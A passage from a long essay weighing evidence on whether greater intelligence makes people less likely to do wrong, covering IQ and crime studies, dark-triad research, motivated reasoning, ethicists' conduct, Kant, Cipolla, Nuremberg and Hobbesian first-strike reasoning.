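Galloway and Pudney (2011), in *Initiation into crime*, reached a similar view from Norwegian police records. By the age of 23, between 22% and 25% of the men they studied had been charged with an offence, ranging from petty theft to violence. Men with higher test scores were much less likely to have been charged, and allowing for family history changed this only slightly. They thought differences in how often offenders were caught were unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

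They also offered an explanation that doesn't involve poor reasoning. A teenager who steals takes time away from school and risks a criminal record, and both lower his future earnings. Someone who expects a good salary has more to lose, so even if everyone foresaw the consequences perfectly, teenagers with poorer prospects would have more reason to steal. On this theory, the more intelligent teenager is like Kant's accountant, who is honest because honesty benefits him, and he might commit a crime that didn't threaten his career.

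Galloway and Pudney's model also implies that if clever people were harder to catch, more of them would commit crimes, because a lower risk of arrest makes crime more worthwhile. This would weaken the tendency for less able people to commit more crime, and could even reverse it.

### Fraud and other white-collar crime

Violence is often impulsive, so foresight may prevent it better than it prevents other kinds of wrongdoing. Fraud takes planning, and it is closer to what people mean when they blame the world's troubles on greed. There is much less evidence about the link between intelligence and fraud. Galloway and Pudney excluded economic offences because there were too few to analyse.

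In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson used a questionnaire about 72 offences to compare 465 people who had an average IQ of about 149 to 756 people whose average was about 115. Most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society for people with exceptionally high IQs, and the rest were prisoners or students at elite universities. According to Quartz, the high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences, including arson, fraud and kidnapping, and had fewer convictions for each offence they reported.

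In Oleson's data, people with higher IQs were more likely to admit to white-collar crime. His trend line starts near IQ 100, where about half of people admitted to at least one such offence, and rises by about three percentage points for every ten points of IQ. But his list of white-collar crimes included copying copyrighted material as well as manipulating accounts and trading on privileged information, and copying is weak evidence of a willingness to commit fraud.

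The comparison has other weaknesses. Only the high-IQ group included prisoners, and people who join a club for geniuses may not resemble other geniuses. One man claimed to have committed more than a dozen unsolved murders, which nobody could check. Oleson calls the results preliminary. His comparison group was also well above average in intelligence, so he couldn't compare the very clever with the people with the highest crime rates. The criminologist Joseph Schwartz, who also found slightly raised rates among the most intelligent, told Quartz that these were still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, a study of Finnish men born in 1987, found that crime mostly fell in a straight line as intelligence rose, with some bending at the very top and bottom.

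White-collar crime also depends on opportunity. Nobody can falsify a company's accounts without access to them, and people with high test scores are more likely to get jobs that provide it. Intelligence therefore adds to their capability, in the sense used earlier, and more fraud among clever people might mean only that more of them have the chance to commit it. *Correlates of “white-collar” offending*, a survey of American prisoners, supports the idea that position matters. People who had committed fraud or embezzlement under federal law were very different from ordinary offenders, while those who had committed fraud under state law were not. The difference was greater for offenders of higher social and economic status.

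A fairer test would compare people with similar opportunities. The criminologist Adrian Raine tried something like this with white-collar criminals. He told The Independent that they had "better executive functions", the mental skills used in planning and making decisions. He studied only 21 white-collar criminals and 21 other people with a similar level of ordinary offending, according to a review of brain-imaging research, *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence*. So we may learn from his result which offenders turn to fraud, but not whether people with better planning skills are more likely to become offenders.

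Company bosses offer another comparison, because they all have opportunities for serious fraud. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015) found in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* that Swedish chief executives had scored higher than the rest of the population on the conscription tests. But the University of Oulu reports, in *The personal backgrounds of top management are reflected in companies' decisions*, that one in three chief executives of listed Swedish companies has a criminal conviction as an adult. In Falk and colleagues' comparison group, who had no violent convictions and were mostly men, about one in five had a conviction for theft, drugs or a traffic offence. Those people were younger than most chief executives, however, and the executives' most common offences were also traffic offences, so the figures provide little evidence about greed.

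Intelligence may make some bosses more careful with the accounts. Kaiser (2026), in *CEO IQ and Accounting Conservatism in Private Firms*, found that Swedish firms whose chief executives had higher IQs kept more conservative accounts, meaning they were quicker to record bad news. The accountant who hid her firm's loss did the opposite. But Kaiser's explanation is that more intelligent executives anticipate losses better and understand why cautious accounts matter for contracts, and they could do both without being any more honest.

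### Intelligence and the dark traits

Psychologists have also asked whether intelligent people have nicer characters. Much of this research concerns the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Machiavellianism is a cold, calculating readiness to manipulate people. Psychopathy combines a lack of remorse and empathy with impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 people and found almost no correlation between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. The average correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.03. These results support neither of two plausible hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people can exploit others because they are good at avoiding the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less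 intelligent people manipulate others because they can't succeed by respectable means.

An earlier analysis had left out prisoners and psychiatric patients. Moritz Michels included such groups in a larger analysis of 143 studies, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, and still found only weak correlations with intelligence: 0.02 for Machiavellianism, 0.02 for narcissism and −0.08 for psychopathy. Differences in intelligence therefore account for about 0.6% of the variation in psychopathy. This link came from the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and a readiness to manipulate people had no connection with intelligence.

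*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019) reports a nearly identical overall correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, −0.07. It found that charming and manipulative traits were associated with slightly higher intelligence, and cold, unemotional traits with slightly lower intelligence. The averages may therefore hide small effects that partly cancel out.

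Michels found a stronger negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence, −0.32, after pooling the original data from seven studies covering 966 people. Most of the seven had shown only about −0.1. Studying one prison at a time can hide a relationship, because most of the people there have similar scores. But pooling can also create a correlation that exists in none of the samples, if one sample happens to have more psychopathic and less intelligent members than another. Michels gives more weight to the average of over a hundred studies than to these seven, which seems right, though the −0.32 is a reason for some caution.

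Michels also mentions honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. The three dark traits seem to have low honesty-humility in common, and earlier research found that it was also unrelated to cognitive ability. More intelligent people get fewer convictions for violence and score lower on the reckless side of psychopathy, but they don't seem to be noticeably less greedy, vain or manipulative. Intelligence may stop people from doing things they would soon regret without making them care more about anyone else.

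### Reasoning for one's own side

People who do wrong often justify what they do. White-collar offenders, for example, may explain their offences as routine business practice, according to the introduction to *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime*, a systematic review. Someone who reasons better might see through such an excuse or think of a more convincing one.

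In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologist David Perkins and his colleagues asked people to write down the arguments on each side of disputed public questions. People with higher IQs produced more arguments for the side they already favoured, but not more for the other side. They presumably could have, since thinking of objections takes the same skill.

The best-known experiment on this subject is by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues, who first reported it in 2013 in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability to reason with numbers, and then showed them the results of an imaginary experiment. Some people saw figures about a new skin cream:

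| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Solving the problem requires comparing proportions, because many more patients used the cream than went without it. About 75% of the patients who used it got better (223 out of 298), compared with about 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128), which suggests that the cream did harm. The cream can seem to work because the largest number is 223, the number of patients who used it and got better. Most people got the problem wrong, and numerate people did better, as one would expect.

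Other people saw the same numbers, but were told they showed whether crime had gone down or up in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public. Kahan and colleagues made two versions by swapping the column headings, so that the correct answer was that the ban had reduced crime in one and increased it in the other. People now did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic and finding the mistake in the obvious answer only when that answer doesn't suit them.

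If that were generally true, it would count against the limited-intelligence account, because intelligence would make people more partisan. But the wider gap among more numerate people has not held up well in later studies. Connor and colleagues (2020) tested 746 people in Western Europe with a version about immigration. People again did better when the answer suited them, but the gap wasn't wider among the more numerate. Persson and colleagues (2021) didn't find the wider gap either, in a replication whose methods they had registered in advance. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large, nationally representative sample of Americans on five political issues and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

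In this last study, numerate people were more accurate whether or not the correct answer suited their politics, which partly supports the limited-intelligence account. But their politics still affected their answers, and numeracy didn't reduce that effect.

Some of the effect may be reasonable. A person who has read ten careful studies in favour of a gun ban has reason to doubt one table that points the other way. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to account for what people already believed, and politics still made a difference. The question was also only about what the table showed, so a good reasoner could have answered it correctly while still distrusting the figures.

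Higher intelligence does not seem to make people better at noticing their own bias. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself the "bias blind spot". For *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich described several common errors to students, such as judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what the person knew at the time. They then asked the students how likely they and other students were to make these errors. Most students thought that others were more prone to them. Students with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as everyone else's, and often slightly larger.

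West and colleagues checked whether the cleverer students really did make fewer errors than their classmates by giving the students problems that people commonly get wrong. Students who claimed a larger advantage over others were only slightly better at avoiding the errors, if at all, so they had little to justify the claim. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) later found no connection between the blind spot and intelligence, but found that people with a large blind spot were more likely to ignore advice and learned less from training meant to reduce bias. So it's doubtful that intelligence makes the blind spot worse, but there is no sign that it reduces it.

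None of these experiments involved anyone doing wrong. Someone who hides a loss stands to gain from it and has to deceive somebody, unlike someone who misreads a table about gun laws. Still, if intelligence doesn't make people impartial about a survey question, it probably doesn't make them impartial when their jobs are at stake.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

General intelligence may be the wrong thing to measure, because someone can be brilliant at geometry but have hardly thought about what they owe to other people. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust therefore studied people who reason about right and wrong for a living.

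*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) surveyed several hundred professors at American universities and compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. The questions covered voting, giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and organs, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. Where possible, the study also checked what the professors did, for example by looking up voting records and sending them emails that seemed to come from students.

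The ethicists behaved no better overall. The clearest gap between opinion and conduct was over meat. About 60% of the ethicists thought it morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the remaining professors. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust asked about their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the remaining professors. The differences in what the groups ate were too small to rule out chance.

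In an earlier study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel reported that recent and fairly obscure ethics books, which few people except specialists would borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than similar books in other areas of philosophy. Students could have taken some of them, and a missing book isn't always stolen. But the result doesn't support the idea that studying ethics makes people more honest.

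Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better than the other professors on most questions. Meat was the exception this time, as ethicists both objected to it more and said they ate less of it.

These findings count against moral intellectualism in its everyday form, since many of the American ethicists who had concluded that eating meat was wrong ate it anyway. A follower of Socrates could reply that they didn't truly know it was wrong. Perhaps some held the view only as a position to defend in seminars. Schwitzgebel has suggested a simpler explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, not good by an absolute standard. A professor who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may feel entitled to eat it after seeing respected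 colleagues do so.

A survey like this can't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they hadn't studied ethics, though. People might go into the subject because they find it hard to behave well, and studying it might have brought their behaviour up to the average. To find out whether moral reasoning changes behaviour, researchers have to give the arguments to some people and not to others.

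### Teaching students about meat

Schwitzgebel ran an experiment with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a philosopher well known for his arguments against eating meat. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) describes how they split 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a video about it, and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The other group did the same with an article on giving to charity.

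Afterwards, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. They counted only purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out drinks and snacks. Before the class, 52% of these purchases in each group contained meat. After the class, the figure was still 52% in the charity group but fell to 45% in the meat group.

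A fall of seven percentage points means about one in seven meat purchases disappeared, a large drop for one article and one discussion. The receipts are better evidence than the students' stated opinions, because students might say what their teachers hoped to hear, but few would change their lunch to please them. Students could have eaten more meat off campus, but there is no obvious reason they would.

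Two things might explain why the ethics class worked when years of studying ethics professionally seem to do so little. The students may never have thought seriously about the question before, while the professors had already made up their minds and settled into their habits. The students also discussed it in a group, where each could see that others took it seriously. If Schwitzgebel is right that people try to be about as good as those around them, the group discussion could matter as much as the arguments. He and his co-authors say they don't know which part of the teaching had the effect.

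The experiment is evidence for a moderate version of the limited-intelligence account. Some students were doing something they would come to think wrong, and they did less of it after someone gave them reasons to stop. But reading someone else's argument didn't make the students more intelligent, and it presumably moved them because many already cared about animals suffering. Most of the meat purchases also continued after the students had heard the case against them.

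### Does reason widen moral concern?

Singer thinks such changes can add up over centuries. He argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning, which people first used to serve themselves and their families, leads them to care about strangers. He compared starting to reason to "stepping onto an escalator that leads upward and out of sight". People may start reasoning for one purpose and find they have to go further than they intended.

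Singer's argument starts with disputes inside a small group. Someone who wants the others to accept what he has done must give a reason they could accept too, because they have no reason to care that it was good for him. If he says that the best hunter should have the largest share, he has to accept the same rule when someone else hunts better. Once people reason like this, each of them has to admit that, from a neutral point of view, his own interests matter no more than another member's. They can then notice that their group is also just one among many, so "because it's us" seems to be a poor reason, just as "because it's me" was. Singer thinks consistent reasoners will eventually extend this reasoning to all of humanity, and then to every animal that can suffer.

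In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker attributes the decline of violence partly to better reasoning. He connects this with the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century. The largest gains were in abstract reasoning, and Pinker suggests that people who are used to thinking abstractly find it easier to put themselves in someone else's position and to ask whether a rule is fair to everyone. He also points to cases in which arguments came before reforms. For example, Cesare Beccaria published his essay against torture and cruel punishments in 1764, and many European states abolished judicial torture over the following decades.

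Evidence about individuals gives Pinker some support. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) followed thousands of British people from childhood. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten were less likely to hold racist views at thirty and more likely to support women having jobs.

However, people's survey answers may make them look better than they are. In *Are Smart People Less Racist?* (2016), the sociologist Geoffrey Wodtke analysed decades of American survey data and found that white Americans who did better on a vocabulary test expressed less prejudice against black people and were more likely to support racial equality in principle. But they were generally no more likely to support policies to achieve it, such as affirmative action, and sometimes less likely. People can oppose a particular policy for reasons unrelated to prejudice.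 Even so, the pattern resembles the one in the ethicists' dinners, where people with better principles were about as willing as others to give something up for them.

Intelligence seems to help people cooperate when cooperating benefits them. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) had people repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The researchers put people with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test in separate groups. When pairs were likely to play together for many rounds, the high-scoring groups learned to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation declined in the low-scoring groups. When pairs were likely to stop soon, the high-scoring groups didn't cooperate much either.

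This is good evidence that intelligence can reduce conflict, and it may explain some of the decline that Pinker describes. People who trade with each other for years gain by keeping their promises, and clever people are better at seeing this and acting on it consistently. But the players were acting in their own interest, and their intelligence made them better partners only while they stood to gain more from future cooperation than from cheating. Singer's argument, by contrast, is supposed to protect people who have nothing to offer in return.

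The historical record also fits Pinker's argument imperfectly. Intelligence test scores were already rising in the decades of the two world wars, and the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg scored well above average. Pinker also credits strong states, trade, the growing influence of women and wider contact between cultures with reducing violence, and their effects are hard to separate from those of better reasoning.

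Clever people have also used reasoning to defend slavery. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and educated people later defended American slavery. Singer could reply that these arguments were bad and that people eventually realized this. That may well be true, but slavery lasted more than two thousand years after Aristotle, and many of its defenders reasoned well about other things.

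Singer's first step may help explain why it took so long. Unless a man needs other people's agreement or wants to be able to justify himself to them, he doesn't have to find reasons they could accept. Slaveholders had to justify themselves to one another, and they could do that without giving any reason a slave would accept.

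## Is a clever wrongdoer more dangerous than a stupid one?

In Sweden, men with higher intelligence scores have fewer convictions for violence. But convictions measure how often people do wrong, and someone who rarely does wrong can still do great damage. Immanuel Kant thought talent and self-control make a bad person more dangerous, while the economic historian Carlo Cipolla thought stupid people do more damage than selfish ones.

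### Kant's cool scoundrel

Kant opens his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. He says intelligence, wit, judgement, courage and perseverance are good in many respects but can become extremely harmful in a person with a bad will. Something is good without qualification only if it stays good whatever else comes with it. As the Kant scholar Allen Wood explains in *The Good Will*, a good will loses none of its goodness when the person's plans fail or turn out badly. A talent becomes less good, or even bad, when its owner has a bad will.

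Kant thinks that coolness makes a scoundrel much more dangerous, as well as more abominable to us. He remarks that the ancients praised self-control, calm deliberation and moderation in the passions without reservation, and that these qualities can even seem to be part of a person's inner worth, but a scoundrel can have them too.

Kant offers no evidence that coolness makes villains more dangerous, but an example shows how it could. Suppose two nephews want their aunt's money. The first loses his temper with her at a family lunch, and she cuts him out of her will. The second visits every Sunday for three years, never mentions money, and waits until she asks him to look after her bank account. He needs patience, steady nerves and a good understanding of her character, which would all be virtues if he were fond of her.

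The example raises a problem for the limited-intelligence account. The account treats fear as a cause of wrongdoing, but fear also prevents a good deal of it. If the first nephew became cleverer and less fearful but still wanted the money, he would be more like the second. A supporter can answer that the cure includes removing greed, and that a nephew without greed would leave his aunt alone. He probably would, unless he wanted the money for something else, such as a political cause.

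Baumeister's view that violence usually follows a breakdown of self-control can be reconciled with Kant's, because the self-control that keeps a man out of a bar fight can also help him carry out a three-year fraud.

Kant also thought that nobody needs "far-reaching penetration" to know what is right. Someone tempted to make a false promise need only ask whether he could want everyone in his position to do the same. Kant surely underestimated how hard some moral questions are. But most theft and fraud isn't hard to judge, so a thief who becomes more intelligent may get much better at stealing while learning little about whether he should.

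### Cipolla's bandits

Cipolla disagrees in *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, concluding that a stupid person is more dangerous than a bandit. He first published the essay privately in 1976, according to Publishers Weekly. It is partly a joke, but readers can still check his reasoning.

Cipolla sorts people by what their actions do to themselves and to others. Intelligent people benefit themselves and others, helpless people lose while others gain, bandits gain while others lose, and stupid people harm others without gaining anything. His "perfect bandit" gains exactly what the victim loses, like a thief who takes £100 and does no other harm. The other amounts in this table are invented.

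| Person | Own gain (£) | Other people's gain (£) | Total (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent person | +50 | +50 | +100 |
| Helpless person | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Perfect bandit | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Thief who strips copper from a railway | +50 | −1,000 | −950 |
| Stupid person | 0 | −100 | −100 |

Cipolla reasons that the perfect bandit leaves society as a whole no worse off, because the bandit only moves money from one person to another. The stupid person destroys £100. Cipolla infers that a society of perfect bandits would stagnate but avoid disaster, whereas stupid people make everyone poorer.

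The argument works only for perfect bandits, and Cipolla says they are rare. He thinks most bandits cause others losses greater than their own gains. His examples include someone who murders for fifty pounds and generals who cause vast destruction to win a promotion or a medal. The copper thief is one of these bandits, and he costs society more than the stupid person does. Skill would increase the damage he does. If the police catch him after two thefts, society loses £1,900, but if he is clever enough to get away with forty, it loses £38,000.

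Even the perfect bandit's total comes to zero only if a pound is worth the same to everyone. If he robs a pensioner who then can't heat her flat, she loses more than he gains. The table also leaves out the money people spend on locks and guards to keep bandits out.

Cipolla also argues that stupid people are harder to defend against. A bandit acts rationally, so his victims can foresee what he will do and prepare for it, but nobody can predict a stupid person. This may be true of ordinary bandits, but people can know what a bandit wants without knowing how he will try to get it, and a clever one studies their defences first. The aunt may well know that some of her relatives are after her money and still not suspect the nephew who visits on Sundays.

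Cipolla also defines intelligent people as those who benefit both themselves and others, so by definition they do no harm, much as in Gawdat's arguments. And his "stupid" people needn't be unintelligent in the ordinary sense, since he jokes that they are just as common among Nobel laureates as among manual workers. He is comparing selfish harm with pointless harm, and a clever person can do either.

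One of his remarks does support the limited-intelligence account. He says a bandit harms others because he is "not intelligent enough" to find a way for both sides to gain. This must be true of some thieves, who would have earned more by keeping their jobs. But suppose a man can gain £100 by robbing someone, while the best honest deal would bring each of them £30. Even if he is clever enough to notice the deal, he will prefer the robbery unless he expects to be punished or cares about the victim.

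### How often and how much

To compare a clever wrongdoer with a stupid one, we need to know both how often each does harm and how serious it is. The expected harm is

H = N × p × S

where N is the number of actions someone takes, p is the chance that any one of them seriously harms somebody, and S is the size of the harm when that happens. Here is an invented example:

| | Actions | Chance of serious harm | Size of harm | Expected harm |
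|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able person | 1,000 | 1% | 1 unit | 10 units |
| More able person | 10,000 | 0.1% | 20 units | 200 units |

Each of the more able person's actions is ten times less likely to cause serious harm, but this person does twenty times as much harm in total. Able people often get more done, and others trust them with riskier work, much as clients trust a skilled mountain guide to take them on more dangerous climbs.

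Greater ability lowers the total only if p falls by a larger factor than N × S rises. In this example, N rises tenfold and S twentyfold, so p would have to fall more than 200-fold, from 1% to below 0.005%.

The danger from the more able person would also be easy to overlook. In 1,000 actions, the less able person can expect to cause about ten small harms, while the more able person has a 37% chance of causing none and could seem harmless to anyone who stopped watching then.

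The formula leaves out benefits. A surgeon who takes on the hardest operations may lose more patients than a cautious colleague but also save more, so people may be right to accept the larger expected harm.

It also matters whether the harm is deliberate or accidental. Suppose that 0.05% of the actions in both rows are deliberate wrongs and the other harmful ones are blunders. Greater ability can reduce the blunders, but even if the more able person made none, their deliberate wrongs would still cause 10,000 × 0.05% × 20 = 100 units of harm, ten times the less able person's total. To get the figure much lower, the person would have to want different things, act less often or have less power to do damage. A supporter of the limited-intelligence account might say that deliberate wrongs would also become rarer as intelligence rose, but that claim needs separate evidence.

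### Fraud and terrorism

Less common types of fraud can cause much larger losses. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. In 90% of cases they stole or misused the organisation's assets, and the median loss in these cases was $100,000. Only 6% of cases involved false financial statements, like those of the accountant who hid her firm's loss, but the median loss in those was $1 million.

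The culprit's position made a similar difference. Ordinary employees committed 41% of the frauds, with a median loss of $50,000, while owners and executives committed 16%, with a median loss of $475,000. If every fraud had been the median size for its group, owners and executives would have caused nearly four times the total losses that employees did. The average loss across all cases was about 14 times the median because a few frauds were very large.

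These figures cover only discovered frauds and don't include the culprits' intelligence. Intelligence may still matter, because clever people are more likely to reach positions where they can commit large frauds.

Economists have looked at ability more directly in research on terrorism. Benmelech and Berrebi (2007), in *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, studied 148 Palestinian suicide bombers who set out to attack Israeli targets between 2000 and 2005. They had no intelligence scores, so they used age and education as rough signs of ability. Of the 42 bombers who failed or were stopped, 7% had more than a secondary education, compared with 23% of the others. In large cities, more educated bombers killed about six more people per attack than less educated ones, but they were less effective than the less educated at less important targets.

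The evidence is thin. Only about 27 of the bombers had gone beyond secondary school, and education made no clear difference to the number of people they injured. Educated recruits may also have been more committed rather than more able. Still, the results fit what Kant's view predicts. When someone intends to do harm, greater ability can increase the chance of success and the number of victims. In the formula, p then rises with ability instead of falling.

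### The Nuremberg defendants

Gustave Gilbert, an American prison psychologist, gave an intelligence test to 21 of the surviving Nazi leaders whom the Allies tried at Nuremberg after the Second World War. Famous Trials, an online archive of court cases, lists scores from 106 for Julius Streicher, who edited an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank. The average was 128. According to The Vintage News (2016), about 2.2% of the population scored 128 or higher.

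The neuropsychologist Eric Zillmer, who later studied the psychologists' records, described the testing in *Bats and Dancing Bears* (Najafi and Zillmer, 2001). Hermann Göring, the highest-ranking Nazi on trial, was delighted with his score of 138 until he found out Schacht and Arthur Seyss-Inquart had scored higher. He then said the test was unreliable.

There are better reasons to be cautious about the scores. The test was adapted from an English one. The prisoners competed with each other and asked to try again after mistakes, which would have raised their scores if Gilbert let them. The published lists also differ slightly. Konstantin von Neurath, a former foreign minister, has 125 in one and 123 in History Room's. But these problems probably aren't large enough to make a group of average intelligence score this high.

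Selection matters more, because these men had become ministers, generals and admirals, and people who reach high positions tend to do well on intelligence tests in other countries too, as Swedish chief executives do. Their average score therefore doesn't show that intelligent people were drawn to Nazism. Gilbert also couldn't test Adolf Hitler, Heinrich Himmler or Joseph Goebbels, who had all killed themselves.

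The verdicts give only weak support to the limited-intelligence account. The three men the court acquitted had an average score of 136, compared with 128 for those it sent to prison and 126 for those it sentenced to death. But these groups are tiny, and two of the three acquitted men, including Schacht, were charged only with planning and waging war, not with atrocities. Seyss-Inquart scored 141, yet as ruler of the occupied Netherlands he worked with the SS to shoot opponents or send them to concentration camps. Ernst Kaltenbrunner scored only 113, but he ran the security police and bore much more responsibility for the genocide than Schacht did. How much harm each man did depended heavily on the office he held.

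The scores refute the idea that high intelligence, at least within the human range, prevents people from taking part in atrocities. They don't show that intelligence made these men take part. To investigate that, Gilbert would have had to compare them with equally prominent Germans who refused, but he tested no such group.

The psychologists didn't find any other defect that the leaders shared. According to Scientific American's *Listening to Stories from Nazis*, the prison psychiatrist Douglas Kelley hoped to identify a "Nazi personality" but concluded that the leaders were sane and that no such personality existed. *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials* (Neuroskeptic, 2015) describes a later study of the defendants' responses to inkblots. Molly Harrower mixed them with other people's responses, including those of Unitarian ministers, and asked ten experts to pick out the war criminals.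 The experts did no better than chance. Perhaps the Nazi leaders had fairly ordinary personalities, or perhaps inkblots are a poor way to detect unusual ones.

Zillmer reached a different conclusion about lower-ranking Nazis after studying inkblot tests of 209 people, including Danish collaborators, at a trial in Copenhagen. He thinks they tended to oversimplify problems and were easily influenced by authority. The same caution about inkblot evidence applies here. If he is right, limited thinking may help explain why people followed the Nazi leaders, much as Gawdat says of his "gullible cheerleaders".

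### The Wannsee conference

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met in a villa on Berlin's Lake Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. According to Jasch and Kreutzmüller, in *The Participants*, ten of the fifteen had been to university and eight had doctorates. They add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now. Eight of the men had studied law, which was common among senior officials then and still is.

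Education is a rougher guide to ability than an intelligence test, and again these were men who had reached senior positions. Education wasn't essential, either. Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, hadn't finished secondary school but was one of the most important people in the room.

The killing had begun before the conference, but the participants could help organise it. Jasch and Kreutzmüller explain that the Nazi authorities ran the genocide like a standard administrative procedure, with several government offices working together. At later meetings, officials discussed what to do with people of partly Jewish ancestry, and whether to impose sterilisation and compulsory divorce. Dividing up the work also let each official see himself as one link in a chain and not personally responsible. Administrative skill may therefore have both enlarged the genocide and made it easier for the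 people involved not to think about what they were doing.

A government with less capable officials might have killed fewer people, though one case can't prove it. Even if it's true, the officials' ability wouldn't explain why they wanted to kill anyone, since they could have used the same skills to run a pension system.

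## Can an agent act as if afraid or greedy without feeling anything?

The officials at Wannsee wanted to do harm. But people also attack each other when they are thinking clearly and would all have preferred peace. If a calm, well-informed person can have good reason to strike first, removing fear won't always prevent the attack. A machine that feels nothing might then attack for the same reason.

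### Fear, honour and interest

Ego, fear and greed are close to the motives in two much older lists. The Greek historian Thucydides describes how Athenian envoys in Sparta, shortly before the two cities went to war in 431 BC, said that Athens had acquired an empire and wouldn't give it up because of fear, honour and interest. Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides into English, named competition, diffidence and glory as the three main causes of quarrel in *Leviathan* (1651). He said that competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety and glory for reputation. Interest and competition are close to greed, diffidence to fear, and honour and glory to ego.

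Hobbes uses "diffidence" to mean distrust of other people, not shyness. He treats it more as a conclusion than an emotion. Some people enjoy conquest and will take more than their safety requires. Others would happily live within modest bounds, but they have no government to protect them and can't be sure which kind of person their neighbour is. If they only defend themselves, they won't last long. So Hobbes thinks even a modest person's most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means overpowering others before they become a threat.

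Someone who reasons like this may well be terrified, but the argument holds even if they aren't. Hobbes's remedy is a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who attacks, so that people no longer need to strike first. It doesn't require them to become braver or calmer. Intelligence plays some part, because he thinks reason shows people that they would be better off under such a ruler.

### A game of striking first

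We can write Hobbes's reasoning as a game. You and your neighbour are both armed and live far from any police, and each of you must decide whether to wait or strike. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for you, and your neighbour's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Your neighbour waits | Your neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 10 | 0 |
| You strike | 9 | 4 |

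You aren't greedy, since you would rather leave a peaceful neighbour alone (10) than attack him (9). But the worst outcome is to wait while he strikes (0), which is worse than if you both strike (4). If q is the chance that he strikes, waiting is worth 10(1 − q) on average, and striking is worth 9(1 − q) + 4q, or 9 − 5q. The two are equal when q is 0.2, so you do better to strike if you think the chance is above 20%.

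Distrust can also build on itself. Suppose you think there is a 15% chance that your neighbour is an aggressor who will strike whatever you do. That alone isn't enough to make you attack. But a peaceful neighbour would have the same doubts about you and might strike as a precaution. If you think the chance of that is 10%, the total risk is 15% plus a tenth of the remaining 85%, or 23.5%, which is enough to make you strike. If he reasons the same way, two peaceful people end up with 4 each instead of 10.

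The economist Thomas Schelling called this process the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is sceptical. He thinks that two states that would both rather wait should be able to settle the matter by talking, and he notes that the political scientist Robert Powell denied that rational adversaries would get into such a spiral. In the example, though, the trouble starts with the possible aggressor. An aggressor would also say that he was peaceful, so talking helps only if there is some way to tell whether the claim is true.

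Fearon's own example is harder to solve. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. This changes the 9 in the table to 12. Each man now does better by striking, whether the other waits (12 instead of 10) or strikes (4 instead of 0). So both strike and get 4, although each would have got 10 if both had waited.

More intelligence doesn't help the gunslingers, since they already understand their situation perfectly. In the laboratory games described earlier, clever players learned to cooperate because they would meet again and could punish anyone who cheated. A dead gunslinger can't punish his killer, so the gunslingers need a sheriff.

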